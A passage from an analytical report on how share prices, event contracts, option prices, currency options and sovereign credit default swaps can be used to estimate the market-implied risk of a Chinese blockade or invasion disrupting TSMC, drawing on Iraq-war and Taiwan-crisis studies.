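The one-day estimates are the smallest because the contract traded thinly. Its last trade of the day could be hours old when the stock market closed, and its price bounced between what buyers offered and what sellers asked. This noise biases estimates towards zero, but less so over longer periods. Leigh and colleagues settled on an effect of about $10 a barrel on the oil price and a 15% fall in American shares, a loss of roughly $1.1 trillion.

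With oil at $35 and the probability of war at 75%, their estimate implied a price of $27.50 without a war and $37.50 with one. Prices for later delivery implied that investors expected the shock to fade. The effect was about $5 for oil delivered in June 2003, $2 for delivery at the end of that year, and almost zero for delivery in 2004.

The 15% fall in shares was an average across very different possible wars. Option prices depend on how likely the index is to end up above or below particular levels, so Leigh and colleagues used them to estimate the range of values investors expected 120 days ahead. They compared this range when the probability of war was high and when it was low, then worked out what spread of war outcomes would explain the difference. Assuming investors were moderately risk-averse, they estimated a 70% chance that war would lower the market by up to 15%, a 20% chance that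 it would lower it by 15–30%, and a 10% chance of a larger fall. An average loss for TSMC would likewise combine very different outcomes, from a short blockade to the destruction of its plants.

Leigh and colleagues warned against relying too heavily on the extrapolation because the contract never traded near 0% or 100%. They also suspected that some of the 15% reflected what investors were learning about the Bush administration's foreign policy in general. Similarly, a Chinese move against Taiwan might raise the odds of a blockade while also leading investors to expect tariffs, sanctions and worse relations with the United States, and the regression would attribute the whole fall in prices to the blockade.

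The relationship can also reverse. Amihud and Wohl (2003), in *Political News and Stock Prices*, studied the same contracts through to April 2003. Before the war, a 10-point rise in the March contract was associated with a fall of about 1.6% in American shares over three days, though the result was only marginally significant. Once the fighting started, a 10-point rise in the June contract was associated with a gain of about 3%, because Saddam's fall now meant a quick end to the war. The same reversal could happen with a contract on China taking control of Taiwan, if investors came to see a rapid Chinese victory as the fastest way to restore chip exports.

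### Comparing days with and without war news

Another method needs no event contract. *The Effects of War Risk on U.S. Financial Markets* (Rigobon and Sack, 2003) compares how prices behaved on days with heavy war news and on other days.

Suppose, for example, that the variance of TSMC's daily return (its average squared move) is 4 on ordinary days and 6 on days with heavy news about Taiwan, and that its covariance with Nvidia's return (a measure of how much the two move together) rises from 2 to 3. If the two sets of days differ only in the amount of Taiwan news, that news accounts for the extra 2 of variance and the extra 1 of covariance, so Nvidia moves half as much as TSMC in response to it. Nvidia's own variance should then rise by 0.5, which is one half squared times 2. A much larger rise would suggest that some other kind of news was also heavier on the days with heavy Taiwan news.

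Rigobon and Sack chose 17 days of heavy war news between 9 January and 17 March 2003, such as the day Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council, and matched them with 17 nearby days. They did not need to decide whether each day's news made war more or less likely, which was sometimes unclear. They left out the day after the first attacks on Iraq because investors had expected the attacks and markets barely moved.

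The study expressed its results relative to the interest rate on two-year American government bonds, which fell when war risk rose. News bad enough to lower that rate by a quarter of a percentage point also lowered the S&P 500 by about 3.8%, raised the price of oil for delivery in a year by $0.77, and raised the extra interest that risky companies paid by 0.34 percentage points. Gold did not respond significantly. War news accounted for at least a fifth of the variance in American shares over the ten weeks.

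These are ratios between assets, and none of them gives the loss per point of probability. They would still help when comparing TSMC's discount with Nvidia's. The earlier example assumed that a disruption would hurt TSMC twice as much as Nvidia, and Rigobon and Sack's method could replace that assumption with an estimate.

For Taiwan, an analyst would first need a list of days with news about the risk of conflict. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessment* (Ho, 2025), a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, offers a possible starting point. Ho had language models list Chinese phrases associated with geopolitical risk to Taiwan, then counted how often those phrases appeared in 3.3 million newspaper articles from 2017 to 2024. The resulting weekly index covers diplomacy, cyberattacks and domestic politics as well as military threats. For instance, it spiked around the 2024 American election,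 an event that could move chip shares through tariffs alone. In quarterly data, Taiwanese share prices rose after jumps in the index. An analyst would do better to use only the index's military category to find candidate weeks, then read the news from those weeks to pick out individual days.

### What Taiwanese shares lost in past scares

The most detailed study of Taiwanese shares, *Hurting without Hitting* (He, Nielsson and Wang, 2015), covers six political shocks. It starts from eight incidents listed by the International Crisis Group or on a Chinese-language Wikipedia timeline of cross-strait relations, and excludes two that had no clear starting date.

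| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 1995 | China announces missile tests after a speech by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui |
| 5 March 1996 | China announces more missile exercises before Taiwan's first presidential election |
| 10 July 1999 | Lee describes relations with China as "special state to state" |
| 3 August 2002 | President Chen Shui-bian speaks of "one country on each side" of the strait |
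| 14 March 2005 | China passes a law authorising "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan declares independence |
| 27 February 2006 | Chen announces that Taiwan's National Unification Council will cease to function |

He and colleagues compared the returns of about 680 Taiwanese companies on the day of each event and the next trading day with their returns in the surrounding weeks. The average share lost 4.06 percentage points over the two days. Taiwan's main index, which gives large companies more weight, lost 3.34 percentage points. For comparison, Leigh and colleagues put the S&P 500's loss at 5.5% in the first two trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The average Taiwanese loss had grown to 10.9% after 20 trading days.

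With only six events, the two-day loss has a wide margin of error, from about 1.3 to 6.8 points. He and colleagues also did not subtract the moves of foreign stock markets, so a global sell-off that coincided with one or two of the events would have inflated the average loss.

The study also used a monthly poll that asked 1,000 people in Taiwan whether relations with China would get better or worse the following month. In 30 of the months between June 2006 and September 2011, the public expected more tension, and the average share's daily return was 0.27 percentage points lower, or about 5.4 points a month. This is hard to accept as a measure of war risk, because it would add up to more than 160 points of lost returns over the 30 months, and the study reports no major incident during the period. The period also included the global financial crisis, and the regression did not control for world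 share prices.

The attempt by He and colleagues to find out why shares fell is more useful for reading war risk. If investors feared war, companies near the likely fighting should have lost more. Taiwan is too small for that comparison, so they compared companies within China. Those based in Shanghai and the south-eastern coastal provinces, within range of Taiwanese missiles, lost an extra 0.54 points over the two days. This difference was only weakly significant, but it remained when they allowed for trade with Taiwan, and companies in the next group of provinces showed no such difference.

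If investors instead feared economic punishment, the companies that Beijing disliked should have lost more. He and colleagues searched news reports for the political ties of founders and managers, and identified 28 Taiwanese companies that leaned towards independence and 41 that leaned towards China. The pro-independence companies lost an extra 0.42 points over the two days. The extra loss was concentrated in industries that exported to or invested in mainland China, and was no worse for well-known consumer brands. This suggests that investors feared pressure from the Chinese government more than a boycott by shoppers. An earthquake in 1999, the attacks of September 2001 and a 2008 dispute with Japan produced no such gap.

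Both fears therefore seem to have mattered, but the tests do not show how much of the 4-point loss each one caused. Even the companies that leaned towards China lost about 3.4 points, probably partly from fear of war and partly from fear of broader trade restrictions, which could hurt Taiwanese companies without stopping chip shipments. Treating the whole fall as war risk would overstate the change in *h*.

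Two of the six events come from the missile crisis of 1995–96. Two later studies, *Political uncertainty and financial market reactions* (Wang and Boatwright, 2019) and *The causality link between political risk and stock prices* (Wang, 2019), deal with the coincidence problem more directly by trying to estimate how share prices would have moved without the crisis. Both treat the crisis as a natural experiment, an outside shock whose timing had little to do with the economy.

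In He and colleagues' events, Chinese shares fell, though by less than Taiwanese ones. In August 2022, however, Chinese chip shares rose. That rise helps to show that the fall in Taiwan had a cause specific to Taiwan, since a slump in chip demand would have hurt both. It also makes Chinese chip companies a poor benchmark for a regression.

Taiwan's stock market had reached a record high by the autumn of 2025 despite Chinese military threats, according to Taiwan Insight's *U.S.-China Competition and the Rise and Fall of Taiwanese Firms* (2025). TSMC's Taipei shares then gained about 50% in 2026, the year China's coast guard began continuous patrols east of the island. Investors may still have been pricing in the danger. Profits from AI could have outweighed a growing discount for the risk of conflict, and a patrol that everyone expects should not move prices on the day it happens.

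Recent events are also hard to use because they coincided with other news. China held exercises around Taiwan on 1 and 2 April 2025, and the United States announced tariffs within hours of their end. Summits between American and Chinese leaders have a similar problem because tariffs and chip export rules are usually on the agenda along with Taiwan. The best events to use are exercises that begin without much notice on a day with little other news.

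### Checking a bad day: 18 November 2025

News reports often give a political reason for a fall in share prices without testing it. When Taiwan's main index lost 2.52% on 18 November 2025, TVBS News ran the headline *Taiwan stock market plunges 2.52% on geopolitical fears* (2025). TSMC fell 2.8%, or NT$40, to NT$1,405, and the chip designer MediaTek fell 4.9%.

The only political event in the report is a remark President Trump had made the day before, accusing Taiwan of stealing chip business and predicting that manufacturing would return to the United States. This threat to trade might lower TSMC's expected profits, but it is little evidence of whether China will blockade the island. Analysts were also waiting for Nvidia's earnings and American employment figures that week, according to the report, so investors had another reason to be nervous about technology shares.

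An analyst can check for a global sell-off by looking up American chip share prices at the previous night's close and Japanese and South Korean chip share prices on the same day. The American prices are from the night before because New York opens only after Taipei has closed. The analyst then uses the previous year's prices to estimate how much TSMC usually moves when these shares do. For example, suppose TSMC usually falls by 0.9% when they fall by 1%. If they fell by 3%, the expected loss is 2.7%, which accounts for almost all of TSMC's 2.8% fall. If they were flat, nearly all of the fall is still unexplained.

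Even a distant war can badly hurt Taiwan's stock market through its effect on world share prices. In Leigh and colleagues' study of 45 stock markets, Taiwan's was among the ten that lost the most as war in Iraq became more likely. Each market's usual sensitivity to world share prices explained much of the difference between countries.

Any price move left over after this check is specific to Taiwan, but it may not reflect conflict risk. To attribute it to conflict, an analyst would want to see, on the same day, the Taiwan dollar weaken, the cost of insuring Taiwanese assets rise and the price of an event contract on a blockade or invasion move.

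### A regression for TSMC

A reader could run a version of the Iraq regression today with daily prices for TSMC's Taipei shares, an event contract on a Chinese blockade or invasion, and an index of foreign chip shares:

TSMC return = *a* + *b* × (change in contract price) + *c* × (foreign chip return) + unexplained remainder

The coefficient *b*, with its sign reversed, is the estimate of *L*. If TSMC's share price falls 0.5% when the contract's price rises 1 point, the estimated loss is 50%. Using five-day changes would reduce the noise from stale prices, as it did for Iraq. All prices should come from the same hour. The contract should also have many months left to run, because its price drifts down as the deadline approaches.

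Without the foreign chip index, AI news stays in the remainder and swamps the effect of Taiwan risk. But including the index removes part of the loss that the regression is meant to find, because Nvidia and most other large chip companies would also suffer in a disruption. Running the regression both ways is sensible. The version with the index estimates how much more TSMC would lose than its peers.

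Risk premiums can also distort the estimated loss. TSMC's price reflects the risk-neutral probability, *q*. A small betting market might be closer to the real-world probability, *p*, because few people use it to insure a portfolio. If *q* stays at twice *p* as both change, the regression overstates the loss by a factor of two.

The biggest obstacle is that the probability hardly moves. The Saddam Security swung by more than 40 points in under five months. Suppose instead that a Taiwan contract moves by a typical 0.2 points a day, that TSMC's unexplained daily moves are typically 1.5%, and that the reader has a year of data, or 250 trading days. The standard error of the estimated loss is then

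1.5 / (0.2 × √250) = 0.47

or 47 percentage points. A true loss of 50% would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cutting the standard error to 10 points would take about 5,600 trading days, or more than 22 years.

Thin trading makes this worse. If half of the variance in the contract's daily changes comes from stale prices and the bid-ask spread, the estimated loss will be about half the true one, no matter how many days the sample covers. A few large surprises would improve the estimate more than years of quiet trading, although they would probably also bring news about sanctions and tariffs. Until then, Rigobon and Sack's method is more promising because it does not use the contract, but it also needs enough days on which Taiwan news clearly dominated.

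Even a successful regression would show only how prices respond to changes in risk, which is not enough to determine the level of risk. For example, TSMC's shares might fall 4% entirely because of a lasting rise in the hazard rate. Under the earlier assumptions of an 80% loss and a 4% gap between the required return and growth, the hazard rate would have risen from zero to 0.2% a year if the shares carried no Taiwan discount beforehand, from 0.9% to 1.2% if they carried a 15% discount, and from 2.4% to 2.8% if they carried a 30% discount. The increase is similar in each case, but the highest final rate is 13 times the lowest.

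## Estimating crash risk from option prices

A put option pays only if a share falls below a fixed price, the strike, so put prices contain fairly direct evidence about the chance of a crash. An analyst can estimate the risk-neutral probability that TSMC's shares will be below a chosen price on a chosen date by comparing puts with different strikes. This doesn't require a forecast of TSMC's profits or an estimate of what the company would be worth without the risk of conflict. But a put pays whatever the cause of the fall, so the main difficulty is working out how much of the probability comes from the risk of a Taiwan disruption.

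### From option prices to a distribution

Suppose an investor buys a put with a strike of $260 and sells one with a strike of $255 and the same expiry date. The pair pays $5 if the share ends below $255, nothing if it ends above $260, and an amount in between otherwise. It is close to a bet that pays $5 if the share ends below $257.50. If the pair costs $1.83, the probability of that outcome is about 1.83 / 5, or 37%.

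The table shows the same calculation with prices from MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing (TSM) Options Chain & Prices*. The prices are from 16 September 2025, when TSMC's ADR closed at $262.11 and the options were three days from expiry.

| Strikes of the two puts | Prices of the two puts | Risk-neutral probability of ending below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| $230 and $240 | $0.129 and $0.241 | 1.1% (below $235) |
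| $240 and $250 | $0.241 and $0.792 | 5.5% (below $245) |
| $250 and $255 | $0.792 and $1.693 | 18.0% (below $252.50) |
| $255 and $260 | $1.693 and $3.521 | 36.6% (below $257.50) |
| $260 and $265 | $3.521 and $6.553 | 60.6% (below $262.50) |
| $265 and $270 | $6.553 and $10.600 | 80.9% (below $267.50) |
| $270 and $275 | $10.600 and $15.212 | 92.2% (below $272.50) |

Subtracting one row from the next gives the chance of the share price ending in a given range. For example, the chance of it ending between $257.50 and $262.50 was 24%. Together, the rows give the whole risk-neutral distribution of the share price on the expiry date.

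Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger published the general result in 1978, building on work by Stephen Ross, according to *Stock Market Insurance Prices*. They let the gap between strikes shrink to nothing. If *P*(*K*) is the price of a put with strike *K* that expires in *T* years, and *r* is now the interest rate, then

*q*(share ends below *K*) = e^(*rT*) × d*P*/d*K*

probability density at *K* = e^(*rT*) × d²*P*/d*K*²

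The first line is the rate at which put prices rise with the strike, as calculated in the table. The second line is how quickly that rate changes. The factor e^(*rT*) adjusts for the buyer paying for the put today and collecting later. *Breeden–Litzenberger Formula*, a set of online notes, writes the density with call options (rights to buy), which give the same answer. The result requires no assumption about how share prices move, but it does assume that investors can exercise the option only at expiry. Holders of TSMC's New York options can exercise early, which makes the puts slightly more expensive, but this matters little for strikes far below the share price.

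### The two-put bound

To measure crash risk, an analyst needs only two puts with strikes far below the current price. Call the lower strike *K*₁ and the higher one *K*₂. Then

*q*(below *K*₁) ≤ e^(*rT*) × [*P*(*K*₂) − *P*(*K*₁)] / (*K*₂ − *K*₁) ≤ *q*(below *K*₂)

This holds because buying the put with strike *K*₂ and selling the put with strike *K*₁ pays *K*₂ − *K*₁ if the share price ends below *K*₁, and nothing if it ends above *K*₂.

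Suppose the ADR trades at $330, the interest rate is 4%, and two-year puts with strikes of $120 and $100 cost $2.60 and $1.80. The $0.80 difference in price, divided by the $20 difference in strikes, is 4.0%, and two years of interest raise it to 4.3%. The risk-neutral probability of ending below $100, a fall of 70%, is therefore at most 4.3%, and the probability of ending below $120 is at least 4.3%. Because the $100 put can never pay more than $100, the probability of ending below $100 must also be at least $1.80 plus interest, divided by $100, or about 2%.

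In *Big Money's Take On Taiwan*, Sebastian describes a real trade from the week of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei in August 2022. The ADR closed at $86.31 on the eve of the visit. A trader bought puts on 2.4 million shares with a strike of $83 and sold the same number with a strike of $74, all expiring that month. The trade cost $3.372 million, or $1.405 a share, and could pay at most $9 a share. Dividing the cost per share by the maximum payout gives 15.6%, an upper limit on the probability that the ADR would be below $74 at expiration.

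That is a very loose limit on the chance of a war, because the higher strike was only 4% below TSMC's share price, which can easily fall that far in a few weeks for ordinary reasons. Sebastian thought the trader probably owned TSMC shares and wanted protection in case the visit went badly.

A single put gives an even looser limit. Trefis' *How To Trade Semiconductor Giant TSM?* (2026) reports that on 17 March 2026 a put with a strike of $240 and a year to run sold for about $17.28 a share. It describes the strike as 30% below the share price, which puts the ADR at about $343. A disruption that destroyed 80% of the ADR's value would leave it at $69, and the put would pay $171. If only a disruption could make the put pay, its price would imply a probability of 10.5% over the year. Many other events could also make it pay, so 10.5% is an upper limit.

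Strikes of $100 or $120 would exclude most of them, but options that far from the share price trade thinly. Options Analysis Suite's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM) Options Chain* (2026) puts the average gap between buyers' and sellers' prices at 25% on 6 November 2026. If both illustrative puts had a gap that wide, the two-put figure could be from 1.4% to 7.3%, depending on where in the gap the fair prices lay.

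The prices of very cheap puts also probably have little to do with anyone's forecast, because a dealer who sells a put for six cents has to cover costs and the possibility of a ruinous loss. In the MarketBeat prices, the two lowest strikes, $210 and $212.50, imply a 0.2% chance that TSMC would lose about a fifth of its value in three days. Repeated all year, that risk would add up to about 15%, which is implausibly high.

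Few of the listed options run long enough to be useful. Of the 18 expiry dates listed on 6 November, 13 were less than a year away and the last was in January 2029. A two-year probability of 4.3% converts to a hazard rate of 2.2% a year, but extending that rate to 2031 is an assumption, because no listed option runs that long.

### When the bound limits disruption risk

The 4.3% is a ceiling on *q* for a disruption only if every disruption within the two years would leave the ADR below $100 at expiry. An 80% loss from $330 would leave it at $66, well below the strike, but a 60% loss would leave it at $132, where both puts expire worthless, so their prices would not measure the chance of a disruption that caused the smaller loss.

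The timing of the event also matters. If the ADR first rose to $600, which is realistic after TSMC's gains in 2026, an 80% loss would take it only to $120. A four-month blockade early in the period might also end in a settlement, giving the shares more than a year to recover before the options expired.

An analyst can allow for this by guessing what share of disruptions would leave the ADR below the lower strike. If only half would, the ceiling doubles to 8.7%.

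The holder of a put on TSMC normally delivers the ADRs and receives the strike price. If the exchange suspended the ADRs, or sanctions froze them, payment might come late or not at all. Investors who worry about this will pay less for the put, so the crash probability calculated from its price will be too low.

### Taking AI crashes out of the tail

Ordinary fluctuations in TSMC's share price can account for all of the illustrative 4.3%. Traders usually quote option prices as implied volatility, the yearly variability of the share price that would justify the option's price in the standard Black–Scholes model. The model assumes that prices move in small steps, with no sudden crashes. On 6 November, options expiring in two years with strikes near the share price had an implied volatility of about 42%. With that volatility, the ADR at $330 and an interest rate of 4%, the model gives a two-put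 figure of 4.6%.

The 42% may already include some fear of war, so this does not prove that the risk of disruption is zero. But at the 0.9% hazard rate from the earlier examples, the chance of a disruption in two years is only 1.8%. An analyst has to detect that 1.8% in a tail that would be more than twice that size even with no disruption risk.

The largest recent jumps in TSMC's implied volatility came from AI news. It rose by half in one day on 27 January 2025, when a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek made investors doubt the demand for chips (Options Analysis Suite, *TSM Options History*, 2025). It reached a one-year high of 64.7% on 20 November 2026 (Options Analysis Suite, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM) Volatility Skew*, 2026), during that month's sell-off in AI shares. An analyst who used implied volatility to measure war risk would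 have concluded that the risk had risen on both dates.

Skew looks more promising because it isolates the price of protection against large falls. It is the difference in implied volatility between puts with strikes below the share price and calls with strikes above it. In the MarketBeat prices, implied volatility was 66% at a strike about 14% below the share price and 57% at a strike about 14% above it, so protection against a fall cost more than the equivalent bet on a rise.

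But skew also moves for reasons unrelated to China. In July 2025, when investors were optimistic about TSMC's coming results, the cost of protection against a fall in its shares, relative to the cost of bets on a rise, reached its lowest level since January, according to Bloomberg's *Options Traders Bet TSMC Shares Will Extend Gains After Results* (2025).

Skew figures also need checking because providers define them differently. Options Analysis Suite gives a skew of +0.182 for 20 November 2026 and interprets it as a premium on calls. But many traders calculate skew as the put's volatility minus the call's, so a positive number means that puts cost more. That meaning seems likelier given the sell-off.

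A better way to remove the AI risk is to calculate the same probability for chip companies that depend less on Taiwan and subtract it from TSMC's. The puts should have the same expiry date and strikes at the same percentages of the share price. The companies should also have similar implied volatility at strikes near the share price, because small differences have a large effect on the probability of a crash. In the standard model, raising volatility from 42% to 50% increases the two-year probability of ending below a third of today's price from 4.6% to 9.5%. Comparing TSMC with a more volatile company could therefore make TSMC's Taiwan risk look negative.

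Suppose that option prices imply a 3.3% chance of a crash for well-matched companies and 4.3% for TSMC. The extra percentage point, or about 0.5% a year, may reflect Taiwan risk. This estimate is too low if a disruption would also ruin some of the other companies. For example, if every disruption would push TSMC below its strike prices and half would do the same to the others, the probability of a disruption would be 2% instead of 1%.

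As with the share-price benchmarks, no company matches TSMC's AI business without also depending on Taiwan, so using several companies and reporting a range of answers is more honest than picking one.

Taiwanese companies outside the chip industry can help show whether a fall in chip stocks reflects fear of a blockade. On 4 December 2026 the Philadelphia chip index fell 6.4%, leaving it 36% below its June high. TSMC's ADR lost 4.7% and closed at $358.41, while two other Taiwanese chip companies, ASE and UMC, each lost more than 4%. Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's main phone company, rose 1.1%, according to 黃 (2026), *費半週線仍收紅 日月光ADR週漲9%*. A blockade would hurt Chunghwa too, so investors were probably reacting to concerns about the chip industry.

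### Options that span a scheduled event

For an event with a known date, comparing options that expire before and after it can remove most of the background risk. Kelly, Pástor and Veronesi (2016) developed this method in *The Price of Political Uncertainty*, which studied national elections and international summits using options on the share indices of 20 countries. For each event, they compared options that expired soon after it with options that expired about a month earlier and a month later. The earlier options offered no protection against the event. The later ones did, but the event affected their implied volatility less because they covered a longer period.

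Kelly and colleagues found that options spanning the event tended to be more expensive. They compared implied volatility, the extra cost of puts with strike prices far below the current price, and the gap between implied volatility and how much prices later moved. Options spanning the event carried a larger premium when the economy was weak and political uncertainty was high, and an event in one country could also raise option prices in others.

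Taiwan's next presidential election allows a rough version of this test. The last four took place between 11 and 16 January, and TSMC has options that expire on 17 December 2027 and 21 January 2028. Variance, the square of volatility, adds up over time, so the two implied volatilities reveal how much movement investors expected between those dates:

variance between two dates = (σ₂² × *T*₂ − σ₁² × *T*₁) / (*T*₂ − *T*₁)

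Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the implied volatilities for the earlier and later expiry dates, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the times until those dates. The table applies the formula to the volatilities that Options Analysis Suite listed for 6 November 2026.

| Period between expiry dates | Implied volatility within the period |
|---|---|
| 17 September to 17 December 2027 | 41.2% |
| 17 December 2027 to 21 January 2028 (election expected) | 44.5% |
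| 21 January to 16 June 2028 | 42.0% |
| 16 June to 15 December 2028 | 42.7% |
| 15 December 2028 to 19 January 2029 (no Taiwanese presidential election) | 46.1% |

The figure for the election period is higher than in the months around it, but it is higher still in the same weeks a year later, when there was no election. TSMC usually publishes its annual results in mid-January, which is a simpler explanation for both increases than a premium for political risk during the election.

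The test is coarse because rounding in the published volatilities could move either January figure by one or two points, but it should still detect a substantial risk. By a rough calculation, a 1% chance of an 80% loss during the election period would raise the January 2028 implied volatility by about 0.7 points relative to December 2027. The actual increase was 0.3 points, compared with 0.2 points a year later. So a year before the election, TSMC's option prices seem to have included little extra war risk for the weeks around it.

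This method cannot measure the chance of a surprise attack. If the risk of an attack is the same every month, it raises the price of all the options, and the comparison with neighbouring expiry dates removes it along with other background risk. The same happens if the risk grows gradually over several years. A result of zero for the election would be equally consistent with no risk of war and with a 3% risk every year. Leigh and colleagues did not need a date in their Iraq study because they compared option prices at high and low probabilities of war, but that requires an event contract whose price moves a lot.

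### Taiwan funds and the Taiwan dollar

Options on a fund that holds many Taiwanese companies would dilute the effect of TSMC's own results. The obvious candidate is EWT, an American-listed fund of Taiwanese shares. *Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (Lee, Shirvani and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 funds with some exposure to Taiwan, shows that EWT has had more extreme falls than a bell curve would predict. The table gives results for EWT, two chip funds and the American market, based on daily returns from February 2015 to February 2025. Negative skewness means that the large moves were mostly falls. Excess kurtosis measures how common extreme moves were, and is zero for a bell curve.

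| Fund or index | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Worst day (log return) | Best day (log return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWT (Taiwanese shares) | −1.74 | 17.3 | −17.0% | +6.5% |
| SMH (chip companies) | −0.40 | 5.0 | −15.6% | +9.8% |
| SOXX (chip companies) | −0.40 | 4.7 | −16.5% | +10.3% |
| S&P 500 | −0.83 | 16.5 | −12.8% | +9.0% |

EWT's lopsided returns are weak evidence of war risk, because the S&P 500 had nearly the same excess kurtosis. No disruption occurred in those ten years, so everything in EWT's tail came from other causes. The figures mainly show that the standard model makes extreme falls too rare. With a more realistic model, ordinary market crashes might account for more of the probability in TSMC's far puts, leaving less for a Taiwan disruption.

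Lee and colleagues also found that the frequency of extreme returns fell with the size of the return at a broadly similar rate across the 30 funds. Chip funds had larger extreme losses mainly because their returns varied more overall. This supports matching companies by volatility before comparing their tails. SMH and SOXX are still poor benchmarks because many of the companies they hold rely on Taiwan.

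Currency options are useful because AI profits affect them less directly. A blockade would almost certainly weaken the Taiwan dollar, so options that pay if it collapses should become more expensive as the risk of conflict grows. But the largest recent move in these options came when the currency strengthened. In early May 2025 the Taiwan dollar rose 8% against the American dollar in two days, after developments in trade talks between the United States and China, according to TraditionData, a seller of currency market data. The implied volatility of one-month options more than doubled.

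That number alone could have been mistaken for a sign of a military crisis. The currency's equivalent of skew, called a risk reversal, is the implied volatility of options that pay if the American dollar rises against the Taiwan dollar, minus that of options that pay if it falls. Fear of a blockade should have raised the risk reversal, but between 29 April and 7 May it fell from −0.95% to −2.65%, as traders paid more for protection against a stronger Taiwan dollar.

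A war scare would have affected both markets, but the implied volatility of TSMC's options was low at the time. It averaged 36.2% in May 2025, about an eighth of the way from its lowest to its highest level of the past year, according to Options Analysis Suite.

For several months before the jump, the risk reversal had stayed between −1% and 0%, so investors were paying no extra for one-month protection against a moderate fall in the Taiwan dollar. They may still have been paying for protection against a collapse, or for protection lasting several years, but that would show up only in options with more distant strikes or later expiry dates.

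## Reading sovereign credit default swaps and war-risk insurance

Credit default swaps (CDS) on governments usually run for five years, longer than any listed option on TSMC, and a single division converts their price into a yearly probability of default. But they cover default rather than war damage, and hardly anyone trades them on Taiwan's government. War-risk insurance does cover war damage, but insurers can change the price of the most common kind within days.

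### From a spread to a probability

The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly premium, called the spread, to insure an agreed amount of a borrower's debt. If the borrower defaults, the seller pays the difference between the debt's face value and its market value. Traders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. *North Korean Nuclear Threat Raises Odds of a South Korean Default* (Kurtz, 2017) reports that South Korea's spread rose from 53 to 60 basis points overnight in April 2017, when North Korea said it was ready to use nuclear weapons if provoked. At 60 basis points, insuring $10 million of South Korean debt cost $60,000 a year.

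Call the spread *s*, and let *R* be the recovery rate, the fraction of face value that the debt is still worth after a default. Each year the seller collects *s* and has a chance *h* of paying out 1 − *R*. The two sides break even when *s* is about *h* × (1 − *R*), so

*h* ≈ *s* / (1 − *R*)

Analysts often assume a recovery rate of 40%, which means a 60% loss on default. Dividing a spread of 60 basis points (0.60%) by that loss gives an implied default probability of 1% a year, or 4.9% over five years. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed recovery rate.

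| Recovery rate | Yearly default rate at 60 basis points | Probability over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 0.75% | 3.7% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 3.0% | 14.1% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 26.6% |

A higher recovery rate reduces the seller's loss on each default, so the same spread implies a higher probability of default. Similarly, assuming a smaller loss raised the hazard rate calculated from TSMC's share price.

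Quoted probabilities are worth checking against the formula. Larry McDonald, a risk analyst whom Kurtz interviewed, said that North Korea's threat had raised the probability of a South Korean default from "maybe 6% to 9%". At a 40% recovery rate, the spreads imply that the five-year default probability rose from 4.3% to 4.9%. The same spreads would match McDonald's figures only if the recovery rate rose from 57% before the threat to 68% after it, and a nuclear threat gives little reason to expect bondholders to recover more.

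### Is there a CDS on Taiwan?

Taiwan's government borrows almost entirely in Taiwan dollars from domestic lenders. Credit default swaps on Asian governments outside Japan usually cover only foreign-currency debt, so a swap on Taiwan would cover very little debt.

Even so, the Taipei Times (2023) reported in March 2023 that the five-year spread on Taiwan had held at 176 basis points since the previous March. Assuming 40% recovery, this implies a default rate of 2.9% a year, or 13.8% over five years. But the 176 was probably an outdated quote, because a traded price would hardly have stayed the same through a year that included Pelosi's visit to Taipei, when Goldman Sachs's index of cross-strait risk reached a record high.

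Trading records are consistent with this. The clearing company DTCC keeps a database of about 98% of the world's CDS trades. Its *CDS Top 15 Report Quarterly Apr 2026* (2026) ranks governments by net notional, roughly the most that sellers would owe after offsetting contracts are cancelled out. Taiwan was not in the top 15 on 27 March 2026, so its net notional was below the $2.3 billion for Spain, which ranked 15th.

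A market can be liquid without ranking in the top 15, but older DTCC data go further down the ranking. *What does the CDS market imply for a U.S. default?* (Benzoni, Cabanilla and colleagues, 2023), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Chicago and New York, lists the 50 borrowers, out of roughly 500, whose CDS traded most. Neither Taiwan nor TSMC made the list in the last quarter of 2022 or the first quarter of 2023, whether ranked by value or by number of trades. In the earlier quarter, eight trades a day were enough for 50th place, so Taiwan's CDS may have traded occasionally but had no liquid market.

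An index of Asian CDS is unlikely to fill the gap. The main one, the iTraxx Asia ex-Japan, draws its members from lists of large debt issuers and actively traded contracts. In July 2026, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed capping the number of governments in the index and adding a list of borrowers with at least $1 billion of debt outstanding.

### China, South Korea, Japan and TSMC

CDS on Taiwan's neighbours do trade heavily. The table combines DTCC's figures with changes in five-year spreads from the Asian Development Bank (2026).

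| Government | Net notional, 27 March 2026 | Change in net notional over a year | Change in spread, 3 November 2025 to 6 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $14.3 billion | +45.5% | +3.2 basis points |
| South Korea | $7.0 billion | +10.3% | +0.1 basis points |
| Japan | $4.1 billion | +17.7% | +5.9 basis points |

China has the largest CDS market of any government, and it grew quickly over the year. This growth does not establish that investors were preparing for a war, because every contract has a seller as well as a buyer, and the amount outstanding does not show why either of them traded.

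Spreads changed very little, although the period included large Chinese military exercises around Taiwan at the end of December 2025. If investors recover 40% after a default, the 3.2 basis point rise in China's spread adds about 0.05 percentage points to the implied yearly default rate. Spreads rose by 2.8 basis points in the Philippines and 4.4 in Indonesia, so China's rise was not unusual for the region. Japan's spread rose more, but the yield on its ten-year bonds also rose by 0.56 percentage points, and investors may have been worried about the cost of its debt.

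South Korea's spread closed at 26.96 basis points on 4 March 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Closing at 26.96bp on the 4th... Lower Than During Yoon's Impeachment Crisis* (2026). This implies a default rate of 0.45% a year, or 2.2% over five years. The war between the United States and Iran had driven South Korean shares more than 4% lower at the open that day, but it had little effect on the spread, which was lower than during the political crisis over President Yoon's impeachment.

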